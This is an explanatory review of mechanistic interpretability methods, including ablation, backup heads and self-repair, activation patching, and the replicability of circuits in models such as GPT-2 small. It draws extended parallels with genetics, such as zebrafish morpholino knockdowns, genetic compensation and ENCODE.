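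Better evidence comes from the training process. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish why a model produced a particular output from why it developed the behaviour. Researchers can study the second question by examining checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) or by changing the training data and seeing whether the behaviour still develops. For example, Biderman and colleagues cite work in which the complexity of sentences in the training data determined whether a model learned grammatical rules or superficial shortcuts.

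### By-products of training

Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) criticises explanations that consider only the finished network. It gives the example of Europeans who once thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being hospitable to an honoured guest. They could see the behaviour, but to understand it they needed to know how the cuckoo had evolved to exploit other birds.

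Saphra suggests that some patterns researchers find in networks are leftovers, like the human tailbone. Early in training, language models behave much like simple tables of which words follow which, and structures from that stage may survive after they have stopped being useful. Other patterns may be side effects that never did anything, which Saphra compares to junk DNA. Interventions won't always show that such patterns are useless, because altering a component can put the network into an unfamiliar state and cause errors unrelated to its normal operation.

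Saphra gives an example from their own research, in which text classifiers trained from different random starting points fell into clusters that generalised differently. The clusters seemed to be distinct solutions, but the networks in one might just have been slower to reach the other. Checkpoints showed that networks near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it during training, although some others moved to the better one. The original interpretation was largely right, but establishing it required the checkpoints as well as the finished networks.

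Class-selective neurons are a good test of whether a striking property matters. These are neurons in image classifiers that respond much more to one class of image, such as cats, than to others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this with

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

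Earlier ablation studies had produced conflicting results on whether class-selective neurons matter. In one study, removing such a neuron impaired recognition of particular classes, but not always the class the neuron responded to most. Leavitt and Morcos argued that ablation couldn't settle the question, because it shows how losing a neuron affects a network that was trained with it, but not whether the network had to develop selective neurons in order to work.

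They instead added selectivity to the quantity that training minimises, to discourage or encourage it across the whole network. Discouraging it improved one network's accuracy on new images by over 2 percentage points. In another, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only about 2 points. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse. They also found that the networks had not merely spread the same selectivity across combinations of neurons.

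So image classifiers don't need highly selective neurons, even though ordinary training produces them. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the selectivity is a by-product. Gradient descent reduces the loss on the training images rather than the error on new ones, so it could favour a property that makes the network generalise slightly worse. And a network that develops selective neurons may use them, even if another network can work without them.

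### Copy suppression and the 76.9% figure

The IOI circuit includes heads that make the right answer less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, on a broad sample of web text similar to the model's training data. It concluded that the head's main role is to stop the model from repeating words too readily. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the network predict "love" again. The head attends to the "love" in the prompt and lowers the score for repeating it, which makes the correct "war" more likely.

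On IOI sentences, the head had previously looked like a "negative name mover", which lowers the score of the correct name. On repeated sequences of random tokens, it had looked like an "anti-induction" head, which suppresses the next item in the sequence. McDougall and colleagues explain both as cases of copy suppression, so each label, based on one narrow task, had described an instance of something more general.

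They report that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect. To calculate this, they removed everything the head does except two things. It could still pass on information from earlier words that the model was strongly predicting, and it could still lower the scores of those same words. They then measured how far this restriction changed the network's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The result is

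effect explained = 1 − (average change with the restricted head / average change with the head's direct effect ablated)

If ablating the head changed the predictions by an average of 0.100 and restricting it changed them by 0.0231, the restricted head would explain 76.9% of the effect.

The figure therefore measures an average effect, not the share of words or prompts for which the explanation holds. Mechanistic Validity mistakenly treats it as that share and describes the remaining 23.1% as cases in which copy suppression isn't the mechanism.

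Other reasonable measures give different numbers. The restricted head preserves 82% of the original head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% if we add up the sizes of the changes regardless of whether they help or hurt. It reproduces the average benefit much better than it reproduces the effects on individual words, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. In a stricter test, which calculated the head's attention from a narrower set of information, 25% of the effect remained, or 61% after an adjustment.

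The combined restrictions preserved 76.9% of this head's effect, a larger share than for any other head in the last three layers. But with only one of the two restrictions in place, many other heads also scored above 50%, so scores of that size are weak evidence of copy suppression on their own. The head's weights also support the explanation. When the researchers used them to calculate what the head does after attending to each token in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 84.7% of cases.

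"Main role" seems a fair description of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, as long as it means a causal role. McDougall and colleagues don't claim to know why the head formed, and they point out that the reason a head forms may differ from the main way it reduces the loss in the finished model. The head also makes the model less overconfident, and training may have favoured it for that reason or for suppressing naive copying by earlier heads.

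The 76.9% and ENCODE's 80% measure different things. ENCODE counted signals, most of which had no demonstrated consequences. McDougall and colleagues started with consequences and measured how much of them one mechanism could reproduce. Their figure depends on the choice of measure, as ENCODE's did, and the paper puts the 76.9% in its abstract and the 45% in an appendix. But their definition is demanding, and the paper reports the alternatives.

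### Does a typical neuron have one main job?

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Based on preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. The models, tools and definitions have changed since then, so the difference doesn't measure how much cleaner neurons have become.

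A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Many neurons in current models can activate in either direction, and Cammarata counts the two poles separately. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative could therefore count as having two clean poles. If clean poles were distributed at random, about 81% of neurons would have two, and some of those would do two unrelated things.

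The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These triggers might seem unrelated in the finished neuron, but its history makes them look like one job with offshoots. That is a good use of training history, but a loose enough definition of "related" could connect almost anything. Cammarata says in a note that the figure varies with the definition of "one thing" and with how many weak activations one includes, and recommends treating it as a rough guide.

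Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more explicit about function. It groups a neuron's activations by the other components that cause them and use them, and calls each group a mode. In a different Qwen model, it finds that most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the rest, while some are polysemantic. The paper also tests written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this test is fairly easy because random text is usually unrelated to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron, though only where its activations were strong.

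*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the network's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for one about the author of a Gospel, John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron would seem to have two unrelated functions, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John".

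Shone and Dunlap report that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result points in the same direction as Cammarata's but measures a different quantity. It counts occasions rather than neurons, and only occasions on which both concepts appear together. A neuron that contributed one concept in some passages and an unrelated one in others could therefore be missed by this count, even though it has no one main job.

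A neuron may also change function after it forms. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a case study in which finetuning, a later round of training for a narrower purpose, reused functions that neurons had acquired earlier. The behaviour a neuron supports in the finetuned model would then be a poor guide to why the neuron developed.

How many neurons a researcher has to examine is a separate question from whether each neuron has one job. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing circuits. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model they tested, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit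 to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each of those neurons has one clear job, explaining how they combine to produce a single token would take a lot of work.

Cammarata's 90% resembles ENCODE's 80% more closely than the copy suppression figure does. Both describe a whole system with one number, and both depend on where researchers draw the line between signal and noise and how generously they define what they count. The title "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" is also much stronger than the note about thresholds. But Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and attaches that note directly to the number. ENCODE's definition was also too generous about whether DNA does anything,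 whereas Cammarata's risks being too generous about whether several activities count as one. A neuron could have a single, easily described job that hardly affects the network's output.

The 90% figure is more informative if the same audit rarely finds "one main job" where there isn't one, for example in random directions or in neurons from an untrained network, and if people who don't know the hypothesis would agree about which jobs are related. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim but had not published the results by 28 November 2026.

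## What does removing a gene or a component show about its function?

Suppose a network needs only one of two attention heads, A or B, to give the right answer. Removing either head alone changes nothing because the other still works. A researcher who removes heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both stops the network from giving the right answer. Finding such a pair by brute force among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take 10,296 tests. If any one of three heads were enough, finding all three would take 487,344 tests.

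Removal can also suggest a function that a component doesn't have. Suppose a component outputs the number 4 on every prompt, and later parts of the network adjusted to that 4 during training. The component carries no information about the prompt, but setting its output to zero gives the later parts an input that never occurred in training, and performance may collapse. A researcher testing arithmetic might then wrongly conclude that the component does arithmetic.

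Geneticists ran into both problems in zebrafish.

### Knockdowns and mutants

In the early 2000s, researchers had no efficient way to mutate a chosen zebrafish gene, so they used morpholinos. A morpholino is a short synthetic molecule that sticks to the RNA copied from a gene and stops the cell from making the protein. This is called a knockdown because it temporarily reduces the gene's product, unlike a knockout, which changes the DNA. Morpholinos reproduced the defects of some well-known mutants, and researchers soon used them on genes for which no mutant existed.

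In *p53 Activation by Knockdown Technologies*, Robu, Larson and colleagues (2007) estimated that 15% to 20% of morpholinos have side effects. These morpholinos killed nerve cells and left embryos with small heads and eyes, whichever gene they targeted. In *Reverse Genetic Screening Reveals Poor Correlation between Morpholino-Induced and Mutant Phenotypes*, Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015) showed that the problem was larger. Once gene editing had made mutants easy to produce, they mutated more than 20 genes and found that few of the mutations harmed embryos. For ten of the genes, the mutants lacked defects that earlier knockdown studies had reported. When they compared published knockdowns with a large existing collection of mutants, about 80% of the knockdown defects were missing from the mutants.

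Mutants can also mislead, so we can't conclude that most of the knockdown results were false. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) studied *egfl7*, a gene active in blood vessels. Knockdown caused severe vessel defects, while mutants looked normal. They then injected the morpholino into the mutants. If the defects were a side effect, they wouldn't depend on the target gene, and the mutants should have been as sensitive to the morpholino as their normal siblings. The mutants were less sensitive.

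Several other genes were more active in the mutants, but not in the knockdown embryos. Supplying some of those genes' products to knockdown embryos repaired the damage. So the mutants probably looked normal because other genes were compensating, and in this case the knockdown better showed what *egfl7* normally does.

How researchers disable the gene can affect whether compensation occurs. *Partial sequence identity in a 25-nucleotide long element* describes a form of compensation that begins when the cell breaks down faulty RNA from the mutated gene. Deleting the whole gene leaves no faulty RNA, so it doesn't trigger this form.

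A case that predates this work shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. Thomas Sargent's laboratory had reported that knocking down the gene *pak4* with a morpholino was lethal and disrupted the formation of some blood cells. Adding *pak4* RNA that the morpholino couldn't bind rescued the embryos, which was then the standard evidence that a defect was real. But Law and Sargent (2014), in *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, found that mutants with no detectable PAK4 protein were healthy and fertile. They ruled out a second copy of the gene and several other ways the mutants might have kept some of its function, and concluded that the knockdown defects were spurious. However, they describe injecting the mutants with a standard control morpholino but not with the *pak4* one. Compensation in the mutants would also explain why they lacked the defects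 that the knockdown caused and *pak4* RNA repaired.

### Controls for gene removal

In 2017 a group of zebrafish researchers updated the rules. Stainier, Raz and colleagues (2017), in *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish*, recommend that researchers

- compare the knockdown with a mutant;
- if the two differ, inject the morpholino into embryos that lack the gene or the site where the morpholino binds;
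- try to rescue the embryo with RNA that the morpholino can't bind, and check that a broken version of that RNA fails;
- target the same gene with a second morpholino or a different method;
- measure the effect at several doses.

The second test is the most informative. Any extra defect the morpholino causes in embryos that lack the gene must be a side effect. If the defect disappears, the mutant may be compensating for the missing gene. Changing only the morpholino's binding site leaves the gene working, so there is nothing to compensate for. *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes* (Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues, 2020) introduces a simple way to do this.

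Removing two genes at once tests for redundancy. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017), a review of such experiments, describes the three cyclin D genes, which help cells divide. Mice missing any one of them have minimal defects. When researchers removed two, the third became more active in some tissues, and the mice had problems only in the tissues where it did not.

### Backup heads and self-repair

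When Wang and colleagues removed the three name mover heads from the IOI circuit, other heads, which they called backup name movers, made up for much of the loss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers reduced the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

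To confirm that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their values in the intact network. The gap then fell by a further 0.57.

Other researchers found similar behaviour outside this task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, knocked out attention layers while a language model recalled facts, and found that the effect of another attention layer grew in compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in a billion-parameter model, using a million tokens of its training data. Other components made up for many of the heads in later layers, though a small loss usually remained.

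Dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero, could be part of the explanation, because it trains a network to work when parts are missing. OpenAI used it to train GPT-2. But McGrath and colleagues also found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which dropout can't explain. The network's weights stay fixed during the test, so it can't adapt as a fish embryo does, and any compensation must follow a rule already in the weights.

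Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose such a rule. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from these neurons along a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between "true" and "false", and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each of 81 later units supported the right answer, and fitted

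support = baseline + γλ

A unit with a baseline of 1 and a γ of −2 has a support of −1 in the intact model, so it works against the right answer. With the signal at zero, its support is 1, so it helps. The same rule gives both values. Of the 81 units, 52 had a clearly negative γ and 16 a clearly positive one. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the rule, all with a negative γ.

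El-Brolosy and Stainier describe a similar case in mice that lack the gene *Rpl22* but still make proteins normally. The RPL22 protein usually suppresses a closely related gene, so when RPL22 is missing, that gene becomes more active and substitutes for it.

The proposal is plausible and fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups respond more strongly as researchers remove more of the name movers. It is less certain that the proposal explains self-repair in general. The true-or-false experiments cover one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie". They also tested the fitted lines mainly at doses between the ones they had used for fitting, where almost any smooth curve would fit well.

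Gong and colleagues found a way to look for backups without testing every combination. They measure the effect of removing each head, first in the intact network and then with the name movers already removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The figure fell to 40% when they first removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, so the result depends on removing the name movers in particular and not just on disrupting the network. Researchers must therefore already know which heads are the name movers. Across 12 further tests on several mechanisms, the average correlation between this ranking and direct measurements of repair was only 0.12.

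### What to put in place of the missing part

A researcher can't simply take a number out of a network's calculations. Something has to replace it, and the choice can reverse the result.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. Ahmad and colleagues convert any replacement value *v* to their scale with

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

where *m* is the midpoint, here 4, and Δ is the activation for the opposite statement minus the activation for this one. For a true statement Δ is −2, so zero ablation gives λ = −4. That doesn't remove the neuron's signal. It sends a "false" signal four times as strong as a real false statement would. For a false statement zero ablation gives λ = 4, which strengthens the right answer. Replacing the activation with the average, 4, gives λ = 0 and does remove the signal. Replacing it with the value from a random statement leaves the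 signal unchanged half the time and reverses it the other half.

Real neurons are less tidy. Ahmad and colleagues found that the average is neutral only across the whole dataset, and can be far from neutral for any one statement. (The choice of replacement also affects which circuit a search finds.)

The direction of patching matters as well. Researchers can start with a normal prompt and replace one component's activation with its value from an altered prompt, or start with the altered prompt and restore the component's normal activation. With two heads, A and B, the results are:

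| Test | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace A in the normal run | Nothing changes | The right answer is lost |
| Restore A in the altered run | The right answer returns | Nothing changes |

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two measurements always differ by an interaction term, which reflects how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the network:

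effect of replacing = effect of restoring + interaction

When two heads contribute to a behavior, the effect of removing one from a normal run equals the effect of restoring it in a run where both are disrupted, plus the interaction between them. If either head is enough, this is 0 = 1 − 1, because removing one changes nothing and restoring one recovers the behavior. If both are needed, it is 1 = 0 + 1, because removing one eliminates the behavior and restoring only one doesn't recover it. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers look unimportant when researchers use the usual method of replacing activations in a normal run. Restoring normal activations in a disrupted run makes other heads look unimportant, such as the duplicate token heads, which have an effect only when later heads are also working.

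How much the two methods disagree depends on how similar the two prompts are. For IOI prompts that differ only in which name is which, the methods ranked heads in GPT-2 small very similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. When the altered prompt used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

Interactions also affect tests of whole circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads reduced the score gap by 3.68, less than replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads alone did. With the circuit disabled, the other 118 heads must have shifted the scores towards the wrong name overall.

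### The patching illusion

Researchers sometimes patch a single direction in a layer's activations instead of a whole component. This can create an effect through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the prompt, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Neither has any role in the network's behaviour. Suppose also that one prompt gives activations (1, 0) and another gives (−1, 0), and that we patch from the second prompt into the first along the diagonal direction, in which both numbers rise equally. The prompts' activations differ by (−2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (−1, −1), so the patched activations are (0, −1). The output changes because the second number has changed, and the diagonal direction looks as though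 it carries the information that the network uses.

Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. One check is to patch only the part of the direction that later layers can use. In the example, that part is the second number, which is 0 for both prompts, so patching it has no effect.

In a published reply, Wu and colleagues argued that some good explanations would also count as illusions by this definition, and that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how they had trained and evaluated their directions. Ahmad and colleagues still describe the claim as contested. The dispute gives no reason to doubt the arithmetic, though, and a researcher who finds a direction by searching for one that changes the output should rule out such an illusion.

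### Removing heads from models of cells

Some networks learn from gene activity in individual cells instead of text, so researchers can compare their parts with known biology. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested one such model, Geneformer, which has 324 attention heads. Kendiukhov ranked the heads by how well their attention matched a database of which genes regulate which, removed the highest-ranked ones, and tested whether the model's attention could still predict which genes change when researchers silence another gene. The intact model scored 0.704, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

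Removing the 50 heads that best matched known regulation gave 0.701, which was not a significant drop, while removing 20 random heads gave 0.697, which was. Removing the best-matching heads changed the model's output 23 times as much as removing the same number of random ones, so the removals were strong enough to matter. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less important than random heads.

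A simpler explanation may be that the removal tests used attention in layer 13, since the intact score of 0.704 matches the one Kendiukhov reports for that layer. If so, nothing removed from a later layer could affect the result, which would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged. Heads that match known regulation are concentrated in the later layers, while random heads come from all layers. The test is also a weak measure of regulatory knowledge, since ranking genes by how much their activity varies scores 0.881 without a model.

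Kendiukhov also found that the separate effects of patching in these models often don't sum to the total effect. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the gap was larger than measurement error could explain.

A second paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), removed SAE features and compared the results with real gene-silencing experiments. The direction of change agreed 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A feature can therefore have a clear causal role in the model's calculations and still be a poor guide to causation in a cell.

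### Which genetic controls carry over?

Removing two genes at once has a direct counterpart in networks, where it is much easier than in mice. Testing several doses also carries over, and Ahmad and colleagues' scale is an example. Using a second reagent is like trying several replacement values, except that two morpholinos against the same gene should give the same result, while zero and average ablation may give different results because they are different interventions.

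Rescue experiments are less useful in interpretability than in genetics. A morpholino may do many things besides blocking its target, so if restoring the target's product repairs the embryo, that is evidence that the defect came from losing the target. Ablation directly changes only the chosen component, so restoring that component's entire output just undoes the ablation. A partial rescue is more informative, such as Quirke's, which restored a head's activation only at certain tokens.

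Injecting a morpholino into embryos that lack its binding site is loosely similar to checking for the patching illusion. Both test whether an intervention still has an effect when its supposed route is unavailable.

The comparison between knockdown and mutant is the hardest to reproduce in neural networks. Ablating part of a trained network is like a knockdown, because the network developed with that part in place. The equivalent of a mutant is a network that never had the part, or never developed the property being studied. Leavitt and Morcos, for example, discouraged class-selective neurons throughout training. Such a network can learn another solution, much as a mutant fish can compensate while it grows.

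## Do published circuits replicate?

Geneticists replicate a finding by looking for it in other people. There is only one GPT-2 small, and every copy of it has the same weights. Another team that runs the same code on the same prompts should therefore find the same circuit, which is a useful check for bugs but not much more. To learn anything else, researchers have to change something:

| What changes | What agreement would count against |
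|---|---|
| The prompts | The circuit depends on particular sentences |
| The settings of the analysis | It depends on an arbitrary choice, such as how to ablate a head |
| The method of finding circuits | The method itself produced it |
| The training run | It is an accident of the random starting weights or the order of the data |
| The model family | It is peculiar to one design or one set of training data |
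| The research team | The first team made a mistake or saw what it hoped to see |

A circuit can pass some of these tests and fail others. Gong and colleagues' measurements of the backup heads, for example, were a replication by a new team on the same network. Replications in new networks are rarer. Biderman and colleagues note that most circuit research covers a single model, often at a single checkpoint. So we usually don't know whether a circuit from GPT-2 small also exists in GPT-2 medium, or whether it would form again if someone retrained GPT-2 small.

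### How many models are enough?

Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* describes a hypothetical researcher who finds two attention heads in Pythia-14m that seem to attach adjectives to nouns, such as "quick" and "brown" to "fox". (Pythia is a family of open language models in many sizes, with checkpoints from throughout training.) If the heads do this in all 1,000 sentences tested, that is strong evidence about how Pythia-14m will handle the next sentence. But it is a sample of one for a claim about language models in general, just as a thousand blood pressure readings from one patient are for a claim about patients.

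If a share *p* of all models have a circuit, the chance that *n* independently chosen models all have it is *p*ⁿ. The 95% lower bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Success in one model gives a lower bound of 5% on the share of models that have the circuit, so it could be absent from 19 models out of 20. The bound rises to 37% with success in three out of three models, and to 74% with ten out of ten. Reaching 95% takes 59 successes without a failure.

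The formula assumes independent draws from the population that the claim is about. Ten training runs that differ only in random seed are independent samples of one training recipe, so ten successes support a claim about that recipe. But they may be little better than one model as evidence about language models in general, because if the circuit forms due to something in their shared training data, all ten will succeed or fail together. Geneticists have a similar problem with relatives, who are not independent samples of a population.

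### The same network with different settings

The first doubts about circuits came from tests that kept the network and the circuit fixed. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* reports that the IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness fell below 50% when Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) used other ablation methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) says that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they can do the task alone and whether the network needs them, citing a 2024 paper by Shi and colleagues as part of the evidence. More recent studies repeat the search for a circuit to see whether it finds the same one again.

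Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, but most researchers now use automated methods. These methods score the edges, or connections between components, and keep the ones that matter most. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested a popular group of these methods, which use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of ten edges each that share seven have an overlap of 7/13, or 54%.

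Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by randomly resampling the original prompts, with repeats, and used each to search for a circuit. The circuits overlapped by 56% on average across three models and three tasks. The overlap was 79% with newly generated prompts and 80% with paraphrased prompts, though they paraphrased prompts for only two of the three tasks.

Part of this variation is real. When calculated exactly, the effect of an edge in GPT-2 small typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The gradient-based estimates were noisier and often varied by more than their average. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring edges can therefore return different circuits because of small differences in score.

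Changing the settings had larger effects. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, one circuit for IOI had an overlap of only 7% with the most typical circuit. But these IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and there is no reason to expect circuits that fail to explain the model to agree with each other. In the Greater-Than task, the model has to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The result for this task is harder to dismiss, because two circuits that each matched the model on about 80% of prompts had an overlap of 9%.

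A preregistered study from August 2026 took this much further on IOI in GPT-2 small. Its author identified seven choices a researcher has to make, including the measure of performance, and took every option from published software. This gave 15,840 combinations. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems reach decisions. Only 7,561 of the combinations produced a statement. Two of these combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time, and the most common statement came from only 41.1% of them. Fixing the measure of performance, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. The median overlap between circuits was 4%, about what two circuits of 25 edges would have if they shared two.

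Much of this disagreement was about size. The circuits had from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges can overlap by at most 0.1% with one of 10,000. Comparing only circuits of the same size, and leaving size out of the statement, reduced the disagreement to 27.1%.

Even that figure is an average of two very different groups. The 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges all gave the same statement. Among smaller circuits of equal size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. The author also ran random circuits through the same rule:

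| Edges in the circuit | Disagreement between circuits found by search | Disagreement between random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Up to 200 edges, the search found circuits that agreed more than expected by chance. The largest circuits agreed perfectly, but this is much less impressive because random circuits of that size agree just as well.

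The study covers one model and one task, and the author discarded 52.3% of the combinations because they gave no usable circuit. The discards were uneven, so some measures of performance count for more than others in the results. The calculation also treats every published option as equally good, although an experienced researcher would probably reject some, and it leaves out some reasonable options that the software didn't offer. The author has preregistered a smaller study of Pythia-160m, with 924 combinations, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

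Researchers following up on 5-HTTLPR had similar flexibility, because they could code the gene and define depression in several ways. They risked finding an effect that didn't exist. GPT-2 small can certainly do the task, so the risk with circuits is instead reporting one of many possible circuits as if it were the only one.

### Can different circuits be the same mechanism?

Low overlap matters less if the circuits do the same thing in the same way. Two genetic studies may report different variants in the same region and still have found the same cause, because neighbouring variants are correlated. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that something similar happens with circuits.

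They used a copying task in which the model has to complete a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. They sorted tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a control that mixed the bands. They then ran ACDC, an automated method that removes the edges with the least effect, three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The circuits for different bands did have different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger, but edges found in only one band's circuit also helped with the other bands. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands without disrupting the task. They call the apparent difference between the circuits "phantom specialization" and compare the extra edges to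 spandrels, a term from evolutionary biology for features that are by-products of something else.

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required recalling a memorised answer. In six networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests used in the main experiment detected the difference. In the main experiment, these tests had 80% power to detect an advantage for a circuit's own band only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The results don't rule out smaller differences, or differences inside a component.

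The preregistered study used their measures to check whether the IOI circuits were also interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected by chance for circuits that are each right on 72% of prompts. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The author concludes that the circuits were not different versions of one mechanism.

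That conclusion seems too strong. Many of the circuits hardly did the task, with accuracy as low as 51% at some sizes, and poor circuits will naturally disagree. Kappa was also below 0.05 among circuits that were right about 95% of the time, but for them it mostly measures whether they fail on the same few prompts. Two circuits could share a mechanism and still fail on different prompts, because each leaves out different parts of the network. The two studies also differ in that Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the method, while the preregistered study changed the method. It would be more informative to take only the IOI circuits that do the task well and test whether edges from one improve another.

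*CircuitSteer* (2026) gives weak evidence for shared mechanisms. Its two circuits for sycophancy, each found from a different sample of examples, overlapped by 58%. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour, and the ones built from these two circuits were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. *CircuitSteer* attributes this partly to averaging, which makes the vectors insensitive to exactly which edges are in the circuit.

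It's also hard to tell which of two circuits is better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits from four automated methods on four tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score on a standard faithfulness measure reproduced the model's behaviour less well. The paper attributes these errors to the test itself, which replaces everything outside the circuit and so changes the conditions in which the circuit works. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that many evaluations also keep every outgoing connection from a component in the circuit, not just the ones the search selected, and that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

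### When the evidence can't decide

More prompts or better estimates would remove some of this instability, but they wouldn't remove non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Researchers can't choose between those explanations by collecting more evidence of the same kind.

For example, suppose either of two heads in a network is enough for the right answer. The circuit with only the first head is then perfectly faithful, and so is the circuit with only the second. More than one explanation of what a circuit computes can also fit. Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two statements is true. It might check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Or it might check for the first without the second, then for the second without the first. Both procedures give the same answers for all four combinations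 of true and false.

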